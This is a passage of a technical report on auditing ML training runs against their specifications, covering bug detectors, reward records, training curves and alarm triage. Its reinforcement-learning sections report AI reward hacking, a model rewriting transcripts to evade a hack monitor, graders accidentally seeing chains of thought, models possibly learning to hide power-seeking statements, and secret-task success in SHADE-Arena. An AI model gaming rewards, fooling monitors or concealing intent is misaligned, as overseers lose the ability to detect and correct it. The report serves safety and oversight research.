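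TrainCheck also helped explain six open bug reports whose causes no one had found. This is better evidence than the reproduced errors, because the researchers didn't know the answers in advance. But users had already noticed something wrong in all six cases, and three ended in an error message or a hang, so those three weren't silent throughout.

In one of them, a model stopped learning after a user changed the program to train on several GPUs. TrainCheck reported that the optimizer's step changed no weights, that it performed no calculations on them, and that there were no gradients to clear. This happened because the user had created the optimizer before wrapping the model for parallel training. Wrapping the model replaced its weights with new tensors, but the optimizer still held the old ones.

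### False alarms and the choice of example programs

To measure false alarms, Jiang and colleagues collected 63 training programs without known bugs and divided them into four classes by task. They learned rules from some of the programs in each class and tested the rules on the rest. The false-positive rate was below 2% in every class when they learned from five or six programs, and below 5% when they learned from two or three.

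More examples help because they reveal which patterns are accidental. When the researchers investigated the optimizer bug above, they used rules from a single example program, and 48 of the 100 reported violations were irrelevant. Seven concerned settings specific to that example, such as the share of values a layer randomly drops. Another 26 were for not calling a function that the user's model didn't need. Someone still has to sort through such reports before treating any as departures from the specification.

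The choice of examples also affects how many real errors TrainCheck finds. The next table covers only the 18 errors it had already detected. The researchers picked the example programs at random from three sources.

| Source of the examples | Number of examples | Average detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| The same program with other settings | 2 | 91% |
| Similar programs | 2 | 82% |
| General tutorials for the same libraries | 5 | 76% |

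If we count the two errors the tool missed, the last figure is about 14 of 20. The missed errors often involved features that few examples use. One was in DeepSpeed's code for mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token. Only 1 of the 15 available tutorials trained such a model. A team with an unusual architecture should therefore learn rules from small trusted runs of its own program as well as from tutorials.

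### What TrainCheck missed and cannot see

TrainCheck missed two of the 20 errors. In one, the program miscalculated the total number of steps and stopped early, although every step it ran was correct. The tool tracks the model and optimizer but not ordinary Python numbers, because tracking those too would be too slow. A clause on totals covers this case, since checking it only requires comparing the step count in the log with the specification.

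The other missed error was in the function that saves checkpoints, which saved an incorrect state even though training was correct. A team can test for this by saving a checkpoint, loading it and comparing every tensor with the original.

The tool also has several general limits:

- **Compiled code:** It interferes with torch.compile, PyTorch's tool for turning Python code into faster code, so it can't inspect the optimized version. It did detect a compiler fault that stopped the model from updating, because the effect was visible from outside. *Demystifying the Silence of Correctness Bugs in PyTorch Compiler* (2026) calls such compilers critical but understudied, and notes that earlier research, including TrainCheck, mainly covers user code and libraries.
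- **Low-level code:** It traces only Python. Much of the work in a large run happens in GPU programs written in other languages, such as those that speed up attention.
- **Numerical faults:** A hash can show that two tensors differ but not by how much. It can't show that gradients are ten times too large.
- **Missing rules:** It can't learn a rule that its examples never demonstrate, and if the examples share a mistake, it may learn the mistake as a rule.

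Numerical checks can make up for some of this. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* proposes measuring how much the size of the weight update changes from one step to the next. If the change is unusually large, the program repeats the step with the same data and weights. On working hardware the result should be the same both times, so a different result suggests that a chip malfunctioned.

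A more basic limit is that TrainCheck learns its rules from other people's programs, not from the specification. The rules describe how training software normally behaves, so they can't establish that the learning rate should peak at 0.0002 or that customer emails are forbidden. A run can also break a learned rule and still follow its specification, for example if a team deliberately freezes a layer. Before the run, a team could review the learned rules, add the ones it wants to its specification and write any missing ones by hand.

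### Later tools and independent evidence

There is little independent evidence about how well TrainCheck works. Gwardys repeats the result of 18 out of 20 but doesn't test the tool. *Beyond Loss and Accuracy*, a conference talk by Jiang and Huang (2026), presents it as a way to observe production training, but Jiang and Huang are two of its creators.

Two newer systems take different approaches and show which faults such rules might miss. *OpGuard* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes one of them, a tool that replays a suspicious run alongside a reference run and finds the first operation whose result differs by even one bit. The tool was developed by TrainCheck's laboratory at the University of Michigan and the technology company ByteDance.

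This comparison is meaningful only if both runs use the same data, random seeds and order of additions. OpGuard fixes these and records a short fingerprint of the tensors entering and leaving each major operation. Its recording also works in programs that use torch.compile. When engineers first apply it to a new model, they typically have to dismiss 2 to 10 harmless differences, such as those in unused padding.

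In one run on more than a thousand GPUs, engineers spent five days looking for the cause of an unusual gradient norm. A timing error in one GPU program had corrupted a few numbers in the embedding layer's gradient. One step later, the loss differed from that of a correct run by only 0.00001. Finding the cause with OpGuard took about 15 minutes.

TrainCheck's rule that copied weights must stay equal might not have caught this fault. Data-parallel ranks combine their gradients before each update, so if one rank contributes a few wrong numbers, all the copies receive the same wrong update and stay equal.

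ByteDance's engineers used OpGuard on 20 production failures, and it led them to the faulty operation in each one. TTrace, which the researchers adapted for the comparison, flagged 11 of the 20. The researchers also tried three older research tools but not TrainCheck. OpGuard is less suited to routine monitoring because its main mode needs a second run and someone who already suspects a problem. A separate mode runs continuously but checks only for hardware faults. It has identified 21 faulty machines that had passed their manufacturers' tests.

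Amazon's system checks the training software before a full run. Wen, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Plumbline* that tools such as TrainCheck and OpGuard share a weakness because they derive their standard of correct behavior from training code. When a framework first supports a new model, all its runs share the same new code, so comparing those runs can miss a fault in that code. Plumbline therefore uses other references where possible, such as files the model's developer released or a separate high-precision calculation of the same step.

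Wen and colleagues applied it to five recent models in three training frameworks and found 61 problems, of which 32 were silent. Checks that compared one part of the training with a reference were the first to detect 29 of the silent problems. The system also does short complete training runs and checks whether they follow their recipe and remain stable, but these runs were the first to detect only one. As with TrainCheck, the people who built the system also evaluated it.

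One of the problems resembles the BLOOM bug, but the BLOOM rule would not have caught it. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash on eight tensor-parallel ranks, the program summed a gradient across the ranks and then summed the result across them again. The copied weights that rescale values in the attention layers therefore received eight times the correct gradient. Every rank made the same mistake, so the copies would still have matched.

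Another problem would not be caught by the rule that the optimizer's step must change the weights. The program stored the weights in BF16 and used a learning rate of 0.000005. Neighboring BF16 numbers near 0.02 are about 0.00012 apart, so an update of roughly 0.000005 usually rounds to no change. In the test, 92% of the sampled weights that should have changed stayed the same, while the loss looked normal. The other 8% changed, and one changed number is enough to give the whole tensor a new hash. A stricter rule would count the weights that change at each step and compare the count with a separate calculation.

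## Checking what was rewarded in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, several programs and models together produce each reward. A mistake in any of them changes what the model learns, even if the training program updates the weights correctly. To check for such mistakes, a team needs to know how each episode got its reward.

### From an episode to an update

Suppose a model writes four answers to the same mathematics problem. For each answer, the training program assembles a text and sends it to the grader, which returns an output such as "correct" or a score out of ten. The program turns this output into a number, may add bonuses or penalties, and compares the result with the rewards for the other three answers. A common method called group relative policy optimization (GRPO) then calculates an advantage for each answer:

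advantage = (reward − average reward in the group) / standard deviation of rewards in the group

Rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0 give advantages of 1, 1, −1 and −1, so the first two answers become more likely and the other two less likely. If all four rewards are equal, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group.

Now suppose that all four answers are correct, but the checking software times out on the fourth and the program records a reward of 0. The first three answers get an advantage of about 0.58 and the fourth gets −1.73. The update pushes the model away from a correct answer, and someone reading a log that holds only rewards can't tell the timeout from a wrong answer. In their survey of reinforcement-learning operations, Zhang and colleagues therefore separate a valid negative verdict from a failed attempt to check. They describe one system that discards an episode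 if its outcome can't be attributed to the model.

A reviewer can use the following records to trace every step that determined what was rewarded. An environment here means a set of tasks and the software in which the model carries them out.

| Record | What it can help establish |
|---|---|
| The full episode, including the chain of thought and any tool calls | What the model did |
| The exact grader input | What information could affect the score |
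| The grader's raw output, including errors and timeouts | Whether a low score was a judgment or a malfunction |
| The final reward and its parts | Whether the program combined scores, bonuses and penalties as specified |
| The advantage, and each update that used the episode | How much the episode influenced the model |
| Versions of the model, grader, environment and settings | Which weights and code produced the other records |

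If the program saves only the answer and a template, a reviewer has to reconstruct the grader input, and the reconstruction will leave out any text that a bug added. Saving the full input takes little storage. One million inputs of 10,000 tokens each, at about four bytes per token, take up 40 gigabytes.

The reward alone doesn't show how much an episode counted in training. Zhang and colleagues describe a case in which software split one episode into several rows of training data. If the program gives every row the same weight, an episode with five rows counts five times as much as an episode with one, even if both earned a reward of 1.

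The mixture of tasks can also change between starting episodes and updating the network. If the program starts equal numbers of coding and mathematics episodes, as specified, but the mathematics episodes finish sooner, they can make up most of the episodes available for training. The survey reports that Apriel-Reasoner's developers adjusted their sampling to correct for this, based on which episodes had finished. A clause about the mixture should likewise apply to the episodes used in updates.

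Many systems generate episodes and update the model at the same time, so an episode may come from weights that are several updates old by the time the program trains on it. The record should therefore identify both the version of the model that generated the episode and the version that was trained on it.

### What the training curves can show

Teams usually watch the average reward, the length of responses, the entropy and the divergence from the starting model. Entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens:

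entropy = −Σ p ln p

The sum covers all tokens in the vocabulary. The entropy is 0.69 if two tokens each have a probability of 0.5, and 0.056 if their probabilities are 0.99 and 0.01.

Divergence, often abbreviated as KL, measures how far the model's predictions have moved from those of the starting model:

divergence = average of ln(current probability / starting probability)

The average covers tokens that the current model writes. A token whose probability has risen from 0.3 to 0.6 contributes 0.69.

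*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, claims that most failed runs show warning signs 30 to 100 steps before the reward visibly breaks. It recommends setting limits before the run and treats a steady fall in entropy from about 0.4 toward values below 0.05 as the most useful warning. It also recommends watching for sudden rises in divergence or gradient norm, and for rewards within each group becoming equal.

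*Towards Robust LLM Post-Training* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2026), which shares some authors with the survey, had tested such signals by injecting 16 kinds of faults into small runs on an arithmetic task. The dataset contained 768 faulty runs and 11 normal ones. In a normal run, the reward rose steadily, entropy gradually fell, divergence stayed within bounds and response length was fairly stable. The table shows how some of the faults changed these patterns.

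| Injected fault | Effect on the curves |
|---|---|
| The model exploits a flaw in the reward | Reward is higher than normal, and entropy changes strongly |
| The model gives empty responses | Reward and response length fall almost to zero |
| Updates are too aggressive | Divergence and response length rise sharply |
| The environment returns corrupted information | Several curves change, especially response length |
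| Advantage estimates are too noisy | All four curves stay close to normal |

Their detector flagged 79% of the obvious faults and 59% of the subtle ones. The reported precision was 99.6% in both cases, but the test included only 11 normal runs, too few to estimate the false-alarm rate well. The figures imply that the detector wrongly flagged one of the 11, so the true rate could be anywhere from well under 1% to about 41%. The researchers also kept only the faulty runs that showed the expected pattern, so faults with no visible effect on the curves were unlikely to be included.

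Without normal runs for comparison, the detector found only 12% of the obvious faults and 1% of the subtle ones. A team can easily repeat a small arithmetic run 11 times, but not the largest run its budget allows.

Identifying the type of fault was harder than detecting that there was a fault. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, for identifying the type was 86% for obvious faults and 42% for subtle ones. The researchers also let a language model change the settings based on the diagnosis. This reduced the measured severity in only 46% of cases, and the typical case became slightly worse.

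According to the survey, similar changes in reward or entropy can have different causes. Each pattern in the next table could come from ordinary learning or from training that departed from the specification.

| Pattern | Ordinary explanation | Possible departure |
|---|---|---|
| Reward rises quickly | The model is learning the task | The grader accepts wrong answers |
| Entropy falls | The model is settling on methods that work | The program omits a specified bonus for varied answers |
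| Responses become longer | Harder tasks need more reasoning | The program omits a specified penalty for length |
| Divergence rises | The model is learning something new | The learning rate is too high |
| Rewards within groups become equal | The tasks are now too easy | The grader gives every answer the same score |

A flat reward is also ambiguous. In one case in the survey, the reward did not grow during training of the model MiniMax-M1. The software that generated responses and the software that updated the model calculated different probabilities for the same tokens. The developers traced most of the error to the model's output layer, and learning resumed after they calculated that layer in a 32-bit format. From the reward curve alone, they might have suspected the grader or the tasks. In another case, models trained in a simulated environment that never changed, and their training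 reward rose while their performance on held-out tests fell.

The practical guide's confidence in early warnings also looks too high. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026) tested automatic monitors on 300 training runs, 100 of which failed. The best one caught 41% of the failures, typically with 60% of the training budget remaining. A simple limit on divergence caught 51%, but the researchers left that result out of the comparison because they had used divergence to label 38 of the failures. All these failures were visible in the runs' own metrics, so such a test wouldn't count a run as a failure if a program broke a prohibition while the model kept learning normally.

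### Reading the episodes

To find out why a reward was high, a reviewer has to read what the model did. Sometimes the model has found a reward hack, a way to earn a high reward without doing the task as intended. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) describes a training run in which a language model monitoring the transcripts exposed reward hacks that affected nearly all the environments.

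A reward hack is consistent with the specification if the specification included the flawed grader. Some hacks would violate a clause such as "the model must not change the tests", and a reviewer could check for violations in stored episodes.

Monitors miss some hacks too. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), which covers its model Claude Mythos Preview, describes a test of a main component of the company's training monitor. The component detected about 90% of a set of realistic hacks often enough to rate them as severe. It missed some cases in which the model did only the part of the task that the grader would check, and one in which the model stated a wrong answer so confidently that the grader accepted it. Anthropic then had Mythos rewrite transcripts that the monitor had reliably caught. After a single rewrite, all the hacks still counted as severe. When Mythos had the monitor's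 reasoning and up to 50 attempts, about 40% no longer did. Anthropic considers this second test unrealistically hard because it doesn't train its models against the monitor.

Monitors work better when they can read the chain of thought, because it often shows what the model is trying to do. This is the main reason to keep the chain of thought away from graders. When OpenAI experimented with giving a model lower rewards if its chain of thought revealed cheating, the model cheated somewhat less, but the monitor missed almost all the remaining cheating. OpenAI advised developers not to put strong pressure on the chain of thought. A grader that can read it may apply such pressure by accident.

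### The accidental grading incidents

Anthropic's risk report, published in April 2026, states that the company doesn't train against chains of thought, with two exceptions. For one early stage of training, the company used filters that could read the chain of thought to select some transcripts from older models. The other exception was a technical error that gave reward code access to the chain of thought in about 8% of reinforcement-learning episodes. The error affected tasks that involve operating a computer through its graphical interface, office tasks, and a small set of science, engineering and mathematics environments. It also affected the training of the earlier models Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

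"Reward code" covers very different graders. A chain of thought would not affect the score from a program that only checks whether a file exists. In some cases, however, the chain of thought reached a preference model, which scores responses by how much people would be expected to like them. It could give a lower score because of something in the reasoning.

Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* points out that this was at least the second independent error that led Anthropic to train against the chain of thought (CoT). An earlier error had affected fewer than 0.01% of the samples for Opus 4.6, mostly near the end of training. Redwood argues that Anthropic should have changed its development process after noticing the earlier error.

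Graders had also seen the chains of thought of an older model, Claude Opus 4. Redwood attributes this mainly to unclear priorities at Anthropic about whether to avoid it. This differs from a technical error because, without a clear rule in the specification on what graders may see, nobody can establish whether the run broke it.

OpenAI found its own case when it built a system to detect this kind of exposure automatically and ran it on past training. According to Redwood Research, the affected language-model grader scored 1.5% of the episodes for GPT-5.4 Thinking. Before OpenAI disclosed this, Redwood had praised the company for apparently keeping its models' chains of thought free of such pressure, and had noted how willing the models seemed to describe their intent to misbehave. Outsiders had seen no sign in the models' behavior that training had departed from its specification.

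### How many episodes a reviewer needs to inspect

If a fraction p of all episodes exposes the chain of thought, a random sample of n episodes misses them all with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of finding at least one:

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p)

The next table applies this to the three errors. For the earliest error, 0.01% is an upper limit, so the true sample size would be larger.

| Share of episodes affected | Sample needed for a 95% chance | Chance of finding one in a sample of 100 |
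|---|---|---|
| 8% | 36 | Over 99.9% |
| 1.5% | 199 | 78% |
| 0.01% | About 30,000 | 1% |

Redwood makes a similar point about Anthropic's larger error, estimating that inspecting 100 random grader inputs would probably have revealed it if the reviewer knew to look for chains of thought. It guesses that noticing the error when it first occurred would have taken a few hours, and building a fairly reliable process to prevent it a couple of weeks. These are an outsider's estimates, and Redwood calls its account of what happened inside Anthropic speculation.

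The formula assumes that the reviewer recognizes every exposure. If the reviewer overlooks half of them, finding the 8% error takes 74 episodes instead of 36. The formula also assumes that the episodes are independent. Thirty-six answers to one problem normally go through the same grader code, so reviewing all of them is little more likely to reveal an error than reviewing one.

Errors like these tend to affect particular environments, because a different team may write the reward code for each one. A stratified sample, which takes some episodes from every environment, is then much more efficient than a random one. Suppose a run has 1 million episodes from 50 environments, and one small environment with 100 episodes always exposes the chain of thought. A random sample would need about 30,000 episodes to be likely to find the error, but a stratified sample finds it with 50, one from each environment.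 If only half of that environment's episodes are affected, taking five from each environment gives a 97% chance of finding one.

Sampling by environment can still miss an error that begins late. If a faulty change to an environment's reward code affects the last 1% of its episodes, a sample of five from that environment has only a 5% chance of including one of them. The reviewer should therefore also sample episodes from each version of the code. Redwood suggests paying particular attention to the parts of training that influence the model most. It thinks even the tiny error in Opus 4.6 could have affected behavior because it came so late.

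To estimate how common an error is from a stratified sample, the reviewer has to weight each environment's result by its number of episodes. Without weighting, the estimate in the example with 50 environments would be 2%, because one sampled episode in 50 is affected, although the true share is 0.01%.

These checks work only if the program stored the grader inputs. If it did, a team can also automatically search all of them for long passages that match the chain of thought from the same episode. The team then doesn't need to rely on sampling to find exact copies, although people may still need to look for summaries or reworded passages. If the inputs weren't stored, a reviewer can read the current code but may not be able to tell what an older version sent to the grader.

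OpenAI has since proposed stricter record keeping. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, argues that developers should have structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement-learning run. According to 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, the guidelines call for automated and human review of datasets, improvements to graders, and tamper-proof records of all interactions during reinforcement learning. To show that training followed a clause about the chain of thought, those records would have to include what each grader received as well as what the model did.

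### Testing whether a grader used the chain of thought

Redwood also describes a test that doesn't require anyone to read the inputs. A program takes random episodes, changes only the chain of thought and reruns the reward code. If the reward changes by more than its usual variation, the chain of thought must be reaching the grader.

Suppose a grader's score for the same episode varies with a standard deviation of 0.5 points on a ten-point scale. The difference between two scores has a standard deviation of about 0.71. The average difference over 400 episodes has a standard error of about 0.035, so an average shift of 0.1 points would be noticeable. The average could still be near zero if the chain of thought raises some scores and lowers others, so the team should also check whether the individual differences are larger than those between two gradings of an unchanged episode.

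This test measures whether the chain of thought affects the grader's score, but the clause in the invented specification forbids giving the grader the chain of thought at all. A grader that receives it but doesn't use it would pass the test and still break the clause. The test also has to use the grader and code from the original run, which is another reason to keep version records.

### Whether the exposure changed the models

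OpenAI concluded that its accidental grading was unlikely to have had a substantial effect. Redwood mostly agrees in its review, which summarizes two main kinds of evidence. First, OpenAI examined the affected graders and found that access to the chain of thought had no easily measurable effect on the rewards they gave. Second, OpenAI's monitorability score, which measures how well a monitor can detect certain behavior from a model's reasoning and actions, stayed fairly constant during the affected stages of training. OpenAI also repeated the training for GPT-5.4 Instant, though not for GPT-5.4 Thinking, and found no effect on the score.

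OpenAI also ran experiments in which it deliberately let graders see the chain of thought. The properties it studied did not change substantially. In all but one of the experiments, graders saw the chain of thought for more samples than they had during the training of any affected released model.

Redwood accepts that this rules out a large, obvious effect, but is still concerned that small effects could matter in a very large run. OpenAI found that graders with and without access to the chain of thought agreed about as often as two graders without access whose prompts differed slightly. If the two without access disagree on 3% of episodes, the comparison can't rule out that the chain of thought changes the score in another 1%. About 6,000 episodes for each pair of graders would be enough to distinguish 3% from 4% at three standard errors. But the 3% depends on which prompts the researchers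 compare, and a larger sample doesn't remove that uncertainty.

The review gives an example of what such measurements might miss. Suppose a model mentions a desire for power in 0.1% of the affected episodes, and the grader lowers the reward only in those. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, that would be 0.1% of 1.5%, or 15 episodes per million. Over a long run, the model might learn to stop mentioning the desire while the rest of its reasoning stayed the same. The monitorability score wouldn't change, but developers would lose a warning sign. OpenAI staff told Redwood they considered this unlikely but could not share their reasons.

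Redwood also roughly estimates how much pressure the exposure could have applied. It assumes that a run might contain 10 trillion tokens, that 1.5% of them were in affected episodes and that the chain of thought changed the outcome in 1% of those episodes. This gives 1.5 billion tokens, which Redwood considers plausibly more reinforcement learning than in almost any published experiment on the subject. Besides assuming the size of the run, the estimate assumes that weak pressure on many episodes has the same effect as strong pressure on proportionally fewer.

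A better measurement would help settle the dispute. Redwood suggests grading the same episodes with and without the chain of thought, averaging the difference in reward over several prompts, and dividing it by the standard deviation of the reward during training. This would show how much the reward depended on the chain of thought. Redwood would also like OpenAI to repeat its experiments with rare statements about misaligned goals, because training may affect those faster or slower than the properties OpenAI studied.

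Redwood writes that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern Redwood would otherwise have had about deploying the affected models. It estimates a roughly 3% chance that the training suppressed mentions of power-seeking goals or similar warning signs. It notes that the evidence wouldn't convince a reader who suspected OpenAI of selecting favorable results.

There is less evidence about the effects of Anthropic's error, although it affected a larger share of episodes. Anthropic writes that it does not know whether the error significantly affected how Mythos reasons. One test replaced the model's reasoning on mathematics problems with a paraphrase. Mythos did just as well, so the original wording apparently contained no hidden useful information. In SHADE-Arena, which tests whether a model can carry out a secret task without a monitor noticing, Mythos succeeded in about 3.8%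 of transcripts with long chains of thought, compared with about 0% for earlier models. Neither result isolates the effect of the error, because Mythos is more capable than its predecessors in many ways and the same error affected its immediate predecessor, Opus 4.6, which therefore can't serve as an unaffected reference.

Measuring monitorability repeatedly during training could help with checking future runs. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) states that the company evaluates monitorability during training as well as before deployment. If a log contains these scores and the dates of changes to the graders, a team can check whether a drop in monitorability began when a grader gained access to the chain of thought. OpenAI has also released datasets and code from its monitorability tests for other developers to use, though some tests rely on private or restricted data.

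A model can also acquire these effects without any exposure in its own training. Developers sometimes train new models on text from older ones, which can pass on habits of reasoning. Rewarding only the final answer can change the chain of thought too. Redwood thinks either practice may have mattered more than OpenAI's accidental grading. A new run could follow its own rule about graders and still produce a model with the effects of a departure in an older model's training. The specification can make such effects traceable by listing every model whose output enters the training data, along with any known departures in that model's training.

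## Deciding whether an alarm is a real departure

An alarm means that a recorded value failed a test. The run may have departed from its specification, but the test may also not suit this run, or the program may have logged the wrong value. A team can avoid wasting days of training by investigating in this order:

1. Confirm that the logged value is right.
2. Repeat the step from a saved checkpoint.
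3. Find the earliest step with a violation.
4. Narrow the fault to one component.
5. Work out which steps and checkpoints it affected.
6. Choose between continuing, rolling back to an earlier checkpoint and restarting.

### How often sound runs raise alarms

If a team uses 100 independent checks, and each has a 2% chance of a false alarm during a run, the chance that a sound run raises at least one is:

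1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ = 0.87

The checks would raise an alarm on 87% of sound runs. Lowering this to 5% would require a false-alarm rate of about 0.05% per check, and limits that loose would miss more real faults.

Limits on noisy values cause more false alarms if the program tests them at every step. When a value follows a bell curve, 0.27% of normal steps fall more than three standard deviations from the average. A limit set at that distance would raise about 13,500 false alarms in the invented run of 5 million steps.

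Jiang and colleagues reported a false-positive rate below 2% for TrainCheck. They don't define the rate exactly, but it is probably the share of rules that fail on a sound program, not the share of runs with a false alarm, because in a later test they exclude the individual rules that caused false alarms. If so, a team with 100 such rules should expect up to two false alarms per run.

The 87% figure doesn't apply to these rules because they aren't independent. For example, the PyTorch function Adam.step calls Adam.adam, so rules about the two tend to fail together. If the 100 rules formed 20 groups of five that always failed together, only 33% of sound runs would raise any alarms, but each of those runs would raise at least five. Five alarms from related rules may therefore be no stronger evidence of a departure than one.

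The share of alarms that are real also depends on how often runs depart from their specifications. Suppose 1 run in 50 does, and a detector flags 90% of those runs and 2% of the sound ones. Out of 10,000 runs:

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| **Departed** | 180 | 20 |
| **Sound** | 196 | 9,604 |

Of the 376 alarms, 180 are real, or about 48%. That share would be 92% if 1 run in 5 departed from the specification and 8% if 1 in 500 did. The 2% false-alarm rate is for the whole detector over a whole run. If the detector consisted of 100 independent checks, each with a 2% false-alarm rate, only about 2% of its alarms would be real, even if it caught every departure.

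A second test can settle many of these cases. If it has the same error rates, is independent of the first and also raises an alarm, the chance of a real departure rises from 48% to about 98%. To keep the tests independent, they should share as little code and data as possible.

### Sorting 100 violations

Jiang and colleagues had 100 rule violations to sort in AC-2665, the earlier case of a model that stopped learning on several GPUs. The rules came from a single example program.

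| Number | Violation | Relevant |
|---|---|---|
| 33 | The program never called AdamW's update function | Yes |
| 18 | The optimizer's step did no calculations on the weights | Yes |
| 1 | Another true violation | Yes |
| 26 | The program never called ReLU, a function that this model didn't need | No |
| 7 | Settings differed from constants in the example program | No |
| 15 | Similar mismatches with the example program | No |

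Of the 52 true violations, 51 concerned the optimizer and could all have occurred because it wasn't linked to the weights in use. The researchers tested this by comparing the optimizer's list of weights with the model's, and the two didn't match. Sorting the violations by function reduced 100 reports to a few questions. Each dismissed violation also needs a reason that someone can check, such as that the model's design doesn't include ReLU.

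### Confirming the log and repeating the step

A metric can change even if the model behaves as before. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a 12-billion-parameter language model for programming whose developers moved it from 32 machines to 16 halfway through training. The load-balancing loss fell noticeably after the move. This loss penalizes a mixture-of-experts model for sending too many tokens to the same experts, the parts that each process some of the tokens.

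The drop came from the way Megatron-LM calculates the loss, which uses a running average of each expert's token count that resets at every step. With half as many GPUs, each GPU processed twice as many mini-batches per step (16 instead of 8, according to the published settings), so the average came closer to the true distribution and the calculated loss was lower. A clause that limits this loss should include the number of GPUs in its precondition.

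Restarts can also make a log look contradictory. Shravan trained the first stage of his 120-billion-parameter model for 3,009 steps, but an error corrupted the last checkpoint. The next stage started from step 2,909, so the logs of the two stages overlap by 100 steps. If a checker combines such logs by step number alone, it finds two values for each overlapping step.

*AutoRL* (2026), a paper on AI agents that manage reinforcement learning, avoids this problem by recording each resumed run's parent and starting checkpoint. For example, the history of a run resumed from step 100 includes the parent's log only up to that step. The system keeps the rest separately.

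If the logged value is right, the team can repeat the step. To judge whether a difference between the results matters, it first has to measure how much correct runs vary. Wen and colleagues set their limit for gradients at four times the noise, which they defined as the larger of the variation between repeated runs and the error due to 16-bit numbers. Without known defects, the largest error was 3.44 times the noise. Where a known defect made the check fail, the smallest error was 4.35 times the noise. The 4.35 figure excludes any defects too small to fail the check, so a result just under the limit is weak evidence that the step was correct. If the system can't complete a comparison, it reports the result as inconclusive, not as a pass.

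Repeating the step is informative only if the program restores the original state. *VibeTraining-Bench* (2026), which tests how well AI agents improve models, describes an agent that tried three times to continue from a trained checkpoint. Each time, the agent gave the wrong folder and the program started from random weights without warning. Correcting the folder raised the score from 0 to 12 out of 50.

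The first loss after loading can reveal such a mistake. When one program loaded the model gpt-oss-20b with some weight matrices transposed, Wen and colleagues measured a starting loss of 17.08 instead of 1.48. The matrices were square, so checking their shapes couldn't detect the error, and the loss still fell during training.

Other parts of the state are easier to miss. In another of Wen and colleagues' cases, the optimizer didn't restore its step count. The resumed run's loss differed from that of an uninterrupted run by up to 3.7%, while repeated uninterrupted runs differed by at most 0.02%. AdamW's running averages start at zero, so it uses the step count to scale them up during the first steps. If the count restarts at zero but the averages don't, AdamW with the common settings of 0.9 and 0.95 multiplies the average gradient by 10 and the average squared gradient by 20. The first update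 is then 10/√20, or about 2.2, times the correct size.

The order of the data can also change. *No Second Run* (2026), a report on training a 30-billion-weight model, found that the training program changed the order when it resumed with a different number of data-parallel ranks. *From a Multilingual Streaming ASR Backbone to Kenyan-Language Systems* (2026) lists several such risks in training speech-recognition models, and the models' developers treat every continuation as a separate experiment.

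A team can check that training resumes correctly from a checkpoint by repeating some normal steps before reaching the alarm. If the checkpoint is from step 40,000 and the alarm from step 40,500, the losses for steps 40,001 to 40,100 should match the original log to within the usual variation. If they don't, the team can't use the repeat to determine whether the alarm was real.

### Finding the first violation and its cause

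The first alarm may come long after the fault began. If the fault leaves a lasting mark, the team can find when it began with a binary search of the checkpoints. BLOOM's training produced about 80 checkpoints in the ten days that its LayerNorm copies drifted apart unnoticed. Comparing the copies in the middle checkpoint would have shown which half contained the start of the drift, and at most seven such comparisons would have narrowed it to a three-hour interval. The team could then have rerun the training steps in that interval. The search can fail if the fault comes and goes.

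Wen and colleagues narrow the cause from the whole run to a rank, a component, an operation and finally a line of code. At each level, a coding agent chooses the test that needs the fewest resources among those that could rule out the current explanation. For example, a run of DeepSeek-V4-Flash on eight machines failed with an out-of-memory error after each GPU in the last pipeline stage requested hundreds of gigabytes at once. A test on a single machine produced the same error in about three minutes, which ruled out communication between machines as the cause. The agent then found an attention operation whose memory use grows faster than the length of the text. The formula for its memory use matched all 16 logged requests exactly.

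A final rerun with only one change confirms the cause, because changing several things at once may solve the problem without showing which change solved it. In *No Second Run*, some layers sent far too many tokens to a few experts, although the average over all layers looked normal. Agents searched more than 130 versions of the training code and 106 settings, and attributed the problem to a change in the load-balancing penalty that interacted with the optimizer.

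The team then weakened the penalty, lowered the learning rate and changed the optimizer for the weights that choose the experts. After 3 trillion tokens, the imbalance in the worst layer was about 5, compared with over 14 in the earlier run. The team acknowledges that it can't tell from this comparison which change helped. The imbalance also rose sharply later in the new run.

Tracing a fault in the data requires searching the data itself. When someone asked an early version of the model for a dinner recommendation, it wrote a quiz question about whether a sentence made sense. Agents wrote a program to detect this pattern, searched the 1,053 subsets of the training data and traced the problem to poorly filtered synthetic questions. People decided which subsets to investigate first and approved the fixes.

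### Choosing between continuing, rolling back and restarting

Every checkpoint saved after the fault began is affected, even if the fault lasted only a few steps, because each update builds on the previous weights. Suppose a fault in the invented run begins at step 2 million and the team finds it at step 2.3 million. Rolling back to a checkpoint from just before the fault means repeating 300,000 steps, which takes about 19 hours, while restarting the run means repeating all 2.3 million, which takes about six days.

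Restarting makes most sense if the fault was there from the beginning, as in SmolLM3's first run, or if little of the run is complete. The team in *No Second Run* planned for this by stopping two pilot runs, after 1 and 3 trillion tokens, before starting a main run of 11.8 trillion. The pilots added about a third to the number of tokens processed. After 1 trillion tokens, the average benchmark score was 47.8 in the first pilot, 52.0 in the second and 56.8 in the main run. The team changed both the data and the settings, so these gains don't measure the effect of fixing faults alone.

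Wrong data is a strong reason to roll back, because later training on the right data can't guarantee that the model loses what it learned from the wrong data. According to the *Bielik 11B v2 Technical Report* (2025), falling benchmark scores usually indicate a problem with the data and are "rarely reversible", though this claim rests on the developers' experience, not an experiment. When Marin rolled back its 32-billion-weight model because of the test questions and the poor shuffle, it discarded 1.07 trillion tokens of training. If a model was trained on data that the specification forbids, a repair during the run can't make the training conform, even if the finished model is good.

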